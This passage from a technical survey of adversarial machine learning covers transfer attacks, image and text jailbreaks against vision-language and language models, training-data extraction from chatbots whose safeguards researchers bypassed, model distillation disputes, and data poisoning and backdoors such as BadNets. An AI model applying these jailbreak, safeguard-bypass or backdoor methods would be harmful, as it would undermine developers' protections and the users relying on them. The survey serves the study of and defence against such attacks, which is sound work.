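One of the defended victims is an adversarially trained classifier. Almost every weak attack scored about 40% against it, including FGSM (40.0%), I-FGSM (39.7%) and MI-FGSM (40.6%). Against ViT, the same three attacks scored between 7.5% and 14.5%.

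A likely explanation is the way Wang and colleagues count successes. Their formula counts every altered photograph that the victim gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. Their adversarially trained model comes from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which used its fast method to train two versions on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 labels. The version trained for a budget of 2/255 mislabels 39.1% of unaltered test pictures, and the version trained for 4/255 mislabels 44.6%.

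If e is the ordinary error rate and s the reported success rate, and the attack never corrects an error by accident, the share of correctly labeled photographs that it spoils is

(s − e) / (1 − e)

With e = 39.1%, I-FGSM spoils about 1% of them, MEF 14% and OPS 36%. These are estimates, because Wang and colleagues did not specify which version they used, and their 1,000 photographs may be easier or harder than the full test set. The randomized smoothing defence also has a floor, at about 26%. Part of I-FGSM's 7.5% on ViT may also be ordinary errors, in which case the attack hardly transferred.

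Targeted attacks provide a check, since an ordinary error rarely produces the label the attacker chose. All but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark scored between 0% and 0.3% on the adversarially trained model. The exception, OPS, scored 45.2%, more than twice its 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. That result looks anomalous, and the test needs to be repeated.

### Forcing a chosen label

Attackers find it much harder to make a transferred attack produce a particular label than any wrong label. Suppose a white-box attack can shift the gap between two labels' scores by 6 points. The victim model scores "cat" 1 point above the next-highest label, "fox", and 5 points above the attacker's target, "lorry". A transferred attack that keeps 30% of its effect shifts the gap by 1.8 points, which is enough to produce "fox" but far too little for "lorry".

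The table compares the success rates of five attacks in untargeted form, where any wrong label counted as a success, and in targeted form, where the victim model had to give a chosen label. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps instead of ten.

| Attack | VGG-16, any label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT, any label | ViT, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
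| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| STM | 90.2% | 14.9% | 56.7% | 3.4% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 4.2% | 52.7% | 1.0% |

BFA did poorly partly because, even on the surrogate, it produced the chosen label for only 24.8% of photographs. The other four attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of photographs on the surrogate, so their success rates fell in the transfer to other models. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture, DeCoWA warps it, and STM changes its style. L2T searches for the best combination of transformations at every step.

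Wang and colleagues describe attacks designed for chosen labels as generally better at this task, but L2T, which was not designed for chosen labels, did better on ViT than all the attacks that were. The best of these specialised attacks, M3D, reached 32.5%. It trains a generator against two classifiers and tries to reduce the disagreement between them.

### Between diffusion models and GANs

Someone who alters a portrait to protect it from editing needs the change to work on whatever generator a stranger uses. Using a budget of 6/255, Zhang and colleagues measured how well this protection transfers between types of generator. They edited protected faces with Stable Diffusion and with StarGAN v2, a GAN that changes features such as hair colour. The table gives the similarity between each result and the edit of an unaltered face. A score of 1 means the two are identical, so lower scores mean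 stronger protection.

| Protection | Stable Diffusion | StarGAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.999 |
| Mist, built for diffusion models | 0.639 | 0.801 |
| Anti-Forgery, built for GANs | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Both models' gradients added | 0.681 | 0.650 |
| ATFS, built for both | 0.512 | 0.523 |

By this measure, each specialised protection, when used against the type of model it wasn't built for, had a little under half the effect of the protection built for that type. Zhang and colleagues call the specialised methods ineffective across types, which overstates the scores but fairly describes the pictures they show. StarGAN could still change the hair colour of a face protected with Mist, and a partly degraded edit may be good enough for someone making a fake. Mist was also weak against a third type of model, an autoencoder that builds pictures from a fixed set of codes. The autoencoder's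 reconstructions had a similarity of 0.919 under Mist, compared with 0.767 under an attack built on that model.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to gradients that are nearly at right angles, although they don't report a measured angle. They also argue that such gradients interfere destructively when added, but the cosine formula suggests a milder problem. The sum of two equally long gradients at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so an attack on both models should keep about 71% of its effect on either. Gradients would cancel only if they pointed in opposite directions. In the experiment, adding the gradients kept 80% of Mist's effect on Stable Diffusion and 77% of Anti-Forgery's effect on StarGAN.

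ATFS avoids the conflict by moving both models' encoder features towards those of one target image, such as a pattern of high-contrast stripes. However, the protector needs the encoder of every targeted model, so the good scores come from attacking both models directly, not from transfer. Zhang and colleagues also showed examples in which the same protection, without adjustment, disrupted DreamBooth, a way of teaching a diffusion model a person's face. DreamBooth belongs to the same family as Stable Diffusion, so this doesn't test transfer to a new type of generator.

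### Pictures shown to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in text, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model carry out requests it should refuse. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether attacks on one such model work on others. The team used gradients to optimise pictures as jailbreaks on open models, tested them on more than 40 models in all, and had another AI model score how harmful and useful the answers were.

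Every optimised picture worked on the model it was built on, usually within 500 steps. None worked on a different model, even when the two shared the same vision encoder or language model. Pictures optimised on an ensemble of eight models worked on all eight but on no others.

To find conditions that would make transfer easier, the team took models with identical starting parameters and trained some of them on additional data. An image built to attack the original model raised the harmfulness score of these models from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. Further training also weakened the attack. An image built to attack a model after one pass through its data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer only by attacking eight models very closely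 related to the target, and even that failed against a related model whose training had an additional stage.

They left open the possibility that transferable attacks exist, and later researchers found some with a different goal. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In examples from *SGHA-Attack* (2026), GPT-4o described a monkey as a baseball player, and Gemini 2.0 described a box as a person launching a kite. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack consistently did better than earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

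These attackers want the model to describe a different picture, not to drop its refusals. Jia and colleagues optimise the picture on several open vision encoders:

minimise Σₘ Dₘ(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(xₜ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fₘ is encoder m, xₜ is the target picture and Dₘ measures how far apart two sets of features are. This is the same as the latent-space attack on autoencoders, but with several encoders instead of one. The attack compares both a summary of the whole picture and groups of features from its patches, because the summary alone loses detail. It relaxes the matching for groups that have no good counterpart in the target, since a forced match may rely on a quirk of one encoder. It also varies brightness and colour balance during the search, much as DIM varies size.

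The attacks' different goals probably explain much of the difference in results. Any encoder that supports accurate descriptions has to distinguish monkeys from baseball players, so encoders from different developers may well learn similar features. A jailbreak picture has to steer a particular language model through the connection between that model and its encoder, which can differ even between models built from the same parts.

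### Text and internal values

Attacks on text can transfer between language models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised added text on open models with a token-by-token search and used it successfully on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this kind of attack on 16 open vision-language models, using only text prompts. They optimised each added text on two models and tested it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and appeared higher when the tested model contained the same language model as one of the two used to optimise the text.

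This contrast between text and pictures led Gupta and colleagues to propose a general rule. Attacks on a model's input data can transfer to another model, but attacks on its internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations happen to align.

Their proof uses two models that compute the same function in different ways. The original model turns an input x into H internal numbers φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). The copy rotates the internal numbers and adjusts the weights to compensate, so its outputs are identical. Any change to x must affect both models equally. A change δ to the internal numbers, however, shifts the original's output by w · δ and the copy's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If δ is the best attack on the original, the share of the effect that survives is again a cosine:

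w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

For a random rotation, the cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). With H = 4,096 internal numbers, that size is about 0.012, so the attack keeps about 1% of its strength and pushes the wrong way half the time.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting parameters. Changes to the pictures worked almost as well on unseen networks as on the surrogates. Changes to the networks' internal values worked far less well on unseen networks, except occasionally in the earliest layer, where the networks had diverged least. For language models, the team optimised 80 embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens. The resulting embeddings almost never worked on independently developed models, though they were also unreliable on the model used to create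 them.

The rule is harder to apply to pictures in vision-language models. Pixels are input data, but Gupta and colleagues treat pictures as changes to the language model's internal state, because an adapter converts the encoder's features into embeddings. They found that different models' adapters produced very dissimilar embeddings. When they skipped the adapter and optimised the embeddings for the language model alone, the attack transferred. This supports their account of the failed jailbreaks, but the attacks by Jia and colleagues also change pixels and do transfer to closed models. Classifying a change as "input" or "internal" therefore doesn't, by itself, reliably predict whether an attack will transfer. Two models that compute the same function have a cosine of 1 for changes to the input, but real models differ, and I-FGSM's results on ViT show that little of an attack's success may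 carry over.

Even attacks on a model's internal values can transfer between models with a shared origin. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The versions' internal values had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models, and attacks on the embeddings of one version often worked just as well on another. If a company fine-tunes an openly available model, attackers can therefore download the original and use it as a close surrogate. The company cannot assume that a little extra training will protect its model. Changing the training procedure sometimes does, as with the related model that resisted attacks made on all eight of Schaeffer and colleagues' surrogates.

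## Attacks that extract training data or copy a model

An attacker can also study a model's answers to learn something the owner wanted to keep private, without changing the model's behaviour. The table compares three such attacks.

| Attack | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A record, and access to the model | An estimate of whether the record was in the training set |
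| Reconstruction | Access to the model, sometimes with part of a record | A training record or a likeness of one |
| Model extraction | Many queries | A copy trained on the victim's answers |

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general form of data leakage. An attacker who recovers a whole record also learns that it was in the training set, but confirming that a known record was in the set reveals nothing more about its contents.

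### Was this record in the training set?

Revealing that a person's data was used to train a model can itself expose sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on scans of cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's scan was in the training set learns that the person was diagnosed with cancer.

The simplest attack guesses that any record with a low loss was in the training set, because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 held back. The guesses were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where the attacker should have been most certain, only 48% were from the training set, because an easy picture has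 a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

Their own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), judges each picture by its own standard. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half of them with the picture and half without it. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p of the correct label and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve. The test compares the victim's value with both groups:

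Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

N is the height of a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², "in" refers to the models trained with the picture, and "out" refers to those trained without it. The attacker calls the picture a member if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test on φ finds more members at the same false positive rate, provided φ follows the two curves exactly.

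Suppose the victim model gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.99, so φ is about 4.6. If φ averages 6 for shadow models trained with the photograph and 2 for those trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, Λ is about 11 and the photograph was probably a member. For an easier photograph with averages of 6 and 5, the same probability gives a Λ of about 0.4, which is weak evidence against membership.

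With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the non-members. At the same false-positive rate, the loss attack identified none. Training so many models takes a lot of computation, although each CIFAR-10 model took only six minutes. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the picture, before the attacker knows which pictures to test. It found at most a fifth fewer members.

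### Why average accuracy misleads

The true-positive rate is the share of training-set members that an attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. If most of the records tested are non-members, even a modest false-positive rate can produce far more false positives than true positives.

If 100 of 10,000 suspects are members, an attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 10 members and about 10 non-members (0.1% of 9,900), so about half the suspects it flags are members. An attack with rates of 60% and 40% flags 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so only 1.5% of those it flags are members, hardly better than the 1% from picking at random.

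On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, the useless attack is 60% accurate and the dangerous one 55%, so average accuracy ranks them in the wrong order. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, only about four points above the loss attack's.

### Membership inference on language models

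A language model assigns a probability to the whole text of a record rather than to a single correct label, so the attacker can use the loss on that text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to one billion parameters, to test LiRA at this scale. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

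When the models trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model, with no steady trend between them. Repetition made the attack stronger. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. This may partly explain why LiRA worked better on image classifiers, which had learned their training images perfectly.

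Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less computation, but they used texts written after the model's training data as non-members, so an attack can do well by recognising newer writing. The results of Hayes and colleagues are more reliable, although AUC also averages over high false-positive rates, and commercial models are much larger than those they tested.

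### Recovering what the model learned

A classifier outputs labels, so an attacker who wants a training picture has to work backwards. In model inversion, they start from noise and adjust it to

maximise log p(y|x) − R(x)

where y is a label and R is a penalty on pictures that don't look natural. Without the penalty, the result may be noise that the network confidently labels "cat", like the samples in Salvatore and colleagues' experiment. Carlini and colleagues distinguish inversion from data extraction because it recovers general details of a class instead of one training example. For "cat", that might be a generic cat. But if each label in a face-recognition system stands for one person, the general details may amount to a recognisable face.

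A generator can output a memorised training record. Carlini, Hayes and others demonstrated this for large image generators in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They generated images and looked for ones that nearly matched a training image. They counted an image as memorised only if its pixel-by-pixel distance from a training image was small, which excluded a generated portrait of Barack Obama that was far from every training image. This test avoids counting a new picture of a familiar face as a copied photograph, but it can miss copies that have been shifted or cropped.

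Later work targeted generators that people fine-tune on a few pictures and then publish. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method for extracting those pictures from the published parameters. Protections that act only during generation don't weaken this attack, because someone who has the parameters can leave the protections out.

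#### Books in language models

For text, researchers can directly calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a training passage. They give the model part of a training document and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that follow in the original. If each of the next 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model reproduces all 50 about 0.5% of the time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Text that a model has not memorised almost never reaches that threshold.

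They ran this test at every tenth character of 200 books, on 14 openly available models. Most models had not memorised most of the books, so an average over many books would have hidden the result for Llama 3.1 70B. That model had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it reproduced nearly the whole book from its first few words.

Exact matching also misses some copies. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a version with at most five small edits was 86%. Larger models generally had a higher risk.

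Commercial chatbots have filters and training meant to prevent such copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots in August and September 2025, measuring how much of a book each reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For the same Harry Potter book, the figure was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The team had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the team's experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

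A famous book probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in quotation, so these results are weak evidence about a private letter that appears once. Developers also can't substitute extraction tests for membership inference tests, or the reverse, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily LiRA could identify it as a member of the training data.

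### Synthetic data can leak real records

A model that generates synthetic tables can reproduce rows it memorised from real data. This is a risk for banks and hospitals, which often hope to share synthetic tables instead of real ones so that no row belongs to a real person. Even a table without copied rows can reveal which records were in the training data. For example, if the generator fits one unusual customer too closely, it may produce several similar customers, which suggests that the real customer was in the training data.

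*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to measure this leakage. The organisers trained diffusion models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Contestants received a list of transactions and had to identify the half that the models had trained on, called members. Some tracks provided only the synthetic data, while others also provided the model. Everyone could practise on 30 shadow models with known training data, which a real attacker might not have. The table shows the share of members that the winning team found at a false-positive rate of 10%, where guessing would also find 10%.

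| Access | One table | Several linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |
| Synthetic data and model | 46% | 35% |

The synthetic data clearly leaked information, but a false-positive rate of 10% is too high for reliable accusations. Among the 10,000 suspects, the best of these attacks would correctly accuse 46 people and wrongly accuse 990. The contest ranked teams only at this rate, so the results in the table do not show whether an attacker could identify a few people with confidence.

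The lower scores for linked tables don't show that those tables are safer. Shafieinejad and colleagues had expected scores at least as high as those for single tables, because contestants could have ignored the extra tables and attacked the transactions alone.

Companies often check privacy by measuring the distance from synthetic records to the closest real ones. According to *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), this check may underestimate leakage. It is designed to find near-copies, while an attack can combine much weaker clues. *MIA-EPT* (2025), for instance, needs only the synthetic data and uses errors in predicting a record's values to judge whether the record was in the training data.

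### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ by one record, and let A be the randomized training procedure. A is differentially private if P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) for every such pair and every set S of possible results. Here ε measures privacy loss, not the perturbation budget. The true-positive rate of any membership attack is then at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack finds at most 0.27% of members, but with ε = 8 the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise during training, which satisfies a version of the definition that allows a small probability of failure. If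 they train a generator this way, its synthetic data has the same protection, however many samples they release. However, training is slower and the model is less accurate. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare cases, because a model can learn little from a record whose influence is limited. The guarantee covers only individual records, so an attacker can still learn facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of ginger cats.

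### Copying a model through its answers

To copy a model, an attacker sends it inputs, records the answers and trains another model to give the same ones. A linear classifier can be copied exactly if it returns its score. The score for an all-black picture is the constant b, and the score for a picture with only value i set to 1 is b plus the weight wᵢ. For a photograph with 150,528 values, 150,529 queries therefore recover every parameter. No similar method works for deep networks in general, so the copy usually only approximates the original and may differ from it on inputs unlike the queries. The attacker can still use the copy as a surrogate for building transfer attacks.

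An attacker can learn more from each answer when copying a generative model than when copying a classifier. A label of "cat" or "dog" carries at most one bit of information, while a language model's answer may contain a thousand tokens, each of which is a training example for the copy. Developers call training one model on another's outputs distillation, and they routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The smaller "student" model may also acquire traits of its "teacher" that nobody intended to pass on.

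Since 2025, unauthorised distillation has been the subject of commercial and political disputes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Individual requests often looked harmless, but coordinated accounts sent the same narrow task tens of thousands of times. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

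Later figures were much larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that six Chinese companies had copied capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common industry practice.

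The number of exchanges doesn't establish how much the copies gained from the original models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), notes that distillation is not illegal and can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can also be useful on a small scale. Researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

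Companies now try to make their models' answers less useful to copiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. Copiers can also train on the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it.

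Anthropic also uses a classifier to block attempts to extract the reasoning. Its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so it could still wrongly block almost 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. The US agencies recommend another defence, in which the victim slightly alters its model's answers to suspected copiers to weaken any model trained on those answers.

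## Poisoning the training data of a classifier

An attacker may be able to poison a classifier just by putting pictures on the web and waiting for a program that collects training data to download them, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018).

The attacker controls some of the data but wants to control the model, so poisoning is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

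choose P to maximise A(θ*), where θ* = argmin over θ of L(C ∪ P, θ)

C is the clean data, P the poison, L the training loss and θ* the parameters that training produces. A measures how well the attacker succeeds. If the goal is general damage, A is the average loss on ordinary pictures. If the goal is one chosen error, A is the probability of a particular wrong label on a single picture, called the target. If the goal is a backdoor, A is the average probability of the attacker's label on pictures that contain the trigger.

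### Moving a boundary by hand

Suppose a classifier looks only at snout length, on a scale from 0 to 10. It averages the lengths for each animal and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages. The training data are:

- Cats: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 (average 2)
- Dogs: 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 (average 8)

The boundary is at 5, so the classifier correctly labels a new dog with a snout length of 5.5. An attacker who wants it labeled "cat" adds k pictures of unusually long-snouted cats, each with a length of 6. The boundary moves to

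b = ½ · [(20 + 6k) / (10 + k) + 8]

Three such cats move it to 5.46, which is not quite enough. A fourth moves it to 5.57, and the classifier now labels the target a "cat". It still labels all 20 original pictures correctly, so a test on those pictures would not reveal the attack. The four added pictures also have correct labels, which makes this a clean-label attack.

The attacker could solve this problem because a formula gives the trained boundary for any choice of poison. Deep networks have no such formula. The attacker would have to train a network from start to finish to evaluate one set of poisoned pictures exactly, and then trace the gradient back through every training step to find out how to adjust their pixels.

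*MetaPoison* (2020) introduced a shortcut that follows training for only a few steps and computes the gradient through those steps. It produced the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from random starting parameters. But it requires a lot of computation because it averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that it takes about 8,900 passes through the training data. Other shortcuts replace the attacker's goal with one that is easier to compute.

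### General damage

The simplest way to make a classifier worse is to change the training labels and leave the pictures unchanged. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) describes label flipping as a version of the two-level problem, in which the attacker may change at most L labels and tries to maximise the error measured against the original labels. With 100 examples and L = 5, there are about 75 million ways to choose five labels to flip, and testing each one requires retraining the classifier. One of the paper's shortcuts is to treat the choice of whether to flip a label as a continuous quantity that the attacker can adjust gradually.

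Early attacks usually targeted support vector machines, which place the boundary to leave a wide margin between the labels. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a finding that flipping 5% of the labels significantly worsens linear support vector machines. The harm depends on which labels the attacker flips, and according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a well-chosen set can harm even a learner designed to tolerate wrong labels.

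In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) altered the image as well as the label. They started with a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training set. A support vector machine's solution usually changes smoothly when one training point moves, so they could calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the decision boundary. They then changed the digit step by step to raise the error on a separate set of 500 digits. A 7 labelled "1" straightened until it looked more like a 1.

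Adding one manipulated image of a digit to a training set of 100 raised the classifier's error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. This did much more damage than adding the same image with only its label flipped. These figures come from example runs with a very small training set, and the attacker knew all the training data. Biggio and colleagues call such complete knowledge generally unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead.

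Shafahi and colleagues cite a later result by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang in which altering 3% of the training data reduced accuracy by 11%, even with strong defences. Large networks may be harder to damage this way. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) note in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that such networks can memorise odd examples without becoming less accurate on clean data. The model's owner will also notice a general loss of accuracy as soon as they test it, but probably won't notice an error on one picture.

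### One chosen error through feature collision

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish, t, as "dog". If the attacker could add the fish to the training set with the label "dog", the network would probably memorise it, but anyone checking the labels could spot the mistake. Shafahi and colleagues instead start with a harmless photograph of a dog, b, and search for a poisoned picture p:

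p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features the network computes just before its final layer. As in the latent-space attack on autoencoders, the first term brings the poison closer to the target and the second limits the visible change. Unlike in that attack, the altered picture goes into the training set.

The poison image looks like a dog, so a person labels it "dog". To fit that label, the network has to move its boundary so that the poison's features fall on the dog side. The fish has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too, even though the attacker never alters its photograph.

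Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that had already learned its features from a large photo collection. They retrained only its final layer, using 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture, which made up less than 0.06% of the data. The attack worked on all 1,099 targets. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 99.5% before the poisoning and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most. The final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could always fit the poisoned picture. They warn that attacks on fine-tuned networks won't generally have a 100% success rate.

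A single poisoned picture failed when the attackers retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this, the attackers used 50 poisons made from different pictures and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. They altered about 0.1% of the data, and the network classified the target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In attacks on airplanes, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence.

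### One chosen error through gradient matching

Feature collision relies on features that stay roughly fixed, so it is poorly suited to a network trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues imitate what the mislabeled target would do to the parameters during training. Let gₜ be the gradient that the target would produce if it were in the training set with the attacker's label, and gₚ the combined gradient of the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. Both are gradients with respect to the network's parameters. The attack adjusts the pixels of the poisons, within an L-infinity budget, to minimise

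1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A small training step of size α against gₚ changes the attacker's loss by about −α(gₜ · gₚ). As long as the cosine is positive, training on the poisoned pictures also pushes the network towards the wrong label for the target, even though the target is not in the training set.

The attacker needs one trained network and the pictures to be poisoned, but not the rest of the training set. The attacker aligns the gradients for that network's parameters, while the victim's network starts from different parameters, which change during training. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment while a victim trained on poisoned data. It stayed positive on average, whereas it became negative during training on clean data.

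Researchers altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255 per pixel value and trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch. The attack succeeded 90% of the time across ten targets, with eight networks for each. *MetaPoison* succeeded 42.5% of the time, and feature collision 1.25%. Training often uses randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image, which can disrupt the attacker's changes. In a related test, including these transformations in the attack raised its success rate from 32.5% to 91.25%.

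On ImageNet, an attack that altered 0.05% of more than a million pictures by up to 8/255 succeeded 80% of the time. Producing the poisoned pictures took less than four hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues describe the effect of such attacks on ordinary accuracy as unnoticeable. They also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose network design they didn't know, with only one target and a larger budget of 32/255. The attacker's label came first in one of five runs and was among the top five labels in all of them.

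### Backdoors

An attacker who can also alter inputs after training doesn't have to choose a single target in advance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied training pictures, put a trigger in the copies, and added them to the training data with labels the attacker chose.

In a test on handwritten digits, the network classified more than 99% of digits with the trigger as the next digit up. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without a backdoor. The attack still worked when only 10% of the training images had the trigger.

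A yellow square the size of a sticky note made a backdoored road-sign detector label 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% without the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Further training weakened the backdoor. In another version of the attack, the detector was only 1.3% accurate on signs with the trigger. After Gu and colleagues retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it was 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger and 74.9% accurate on signs without it. A clean network retrained in the same way scored 70.2% on signs with the trigger, so the backdoor lowered accuracy by only about nine points. Multiplying the weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20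 before retraining lowered accuracy with the trigger to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy without it to 68.3%.

Turner and colleagues showed that an attacker needs to control only the training data, whereas Gu and colleagues had assumed that the attacker ran the original training. On CIFAR-10, Turner's group planted the same kind of backdoor by altering 75 of the 50,000 pictures (0.15%). Most of the altered pictures had obviously wrong labels, such as a dog labeled "bird", so a person checking the most unusual examples could find some of them.

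#### Clean-label backdoors

Putting the trigger only on correctly labelled pictures hardly works. When Turner and colleagues added it to a quarter of the pictures with the attacker's target label, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible labels. A network that can recognise a bird by its wings and beak tends to learn little about a pattern in the corner.

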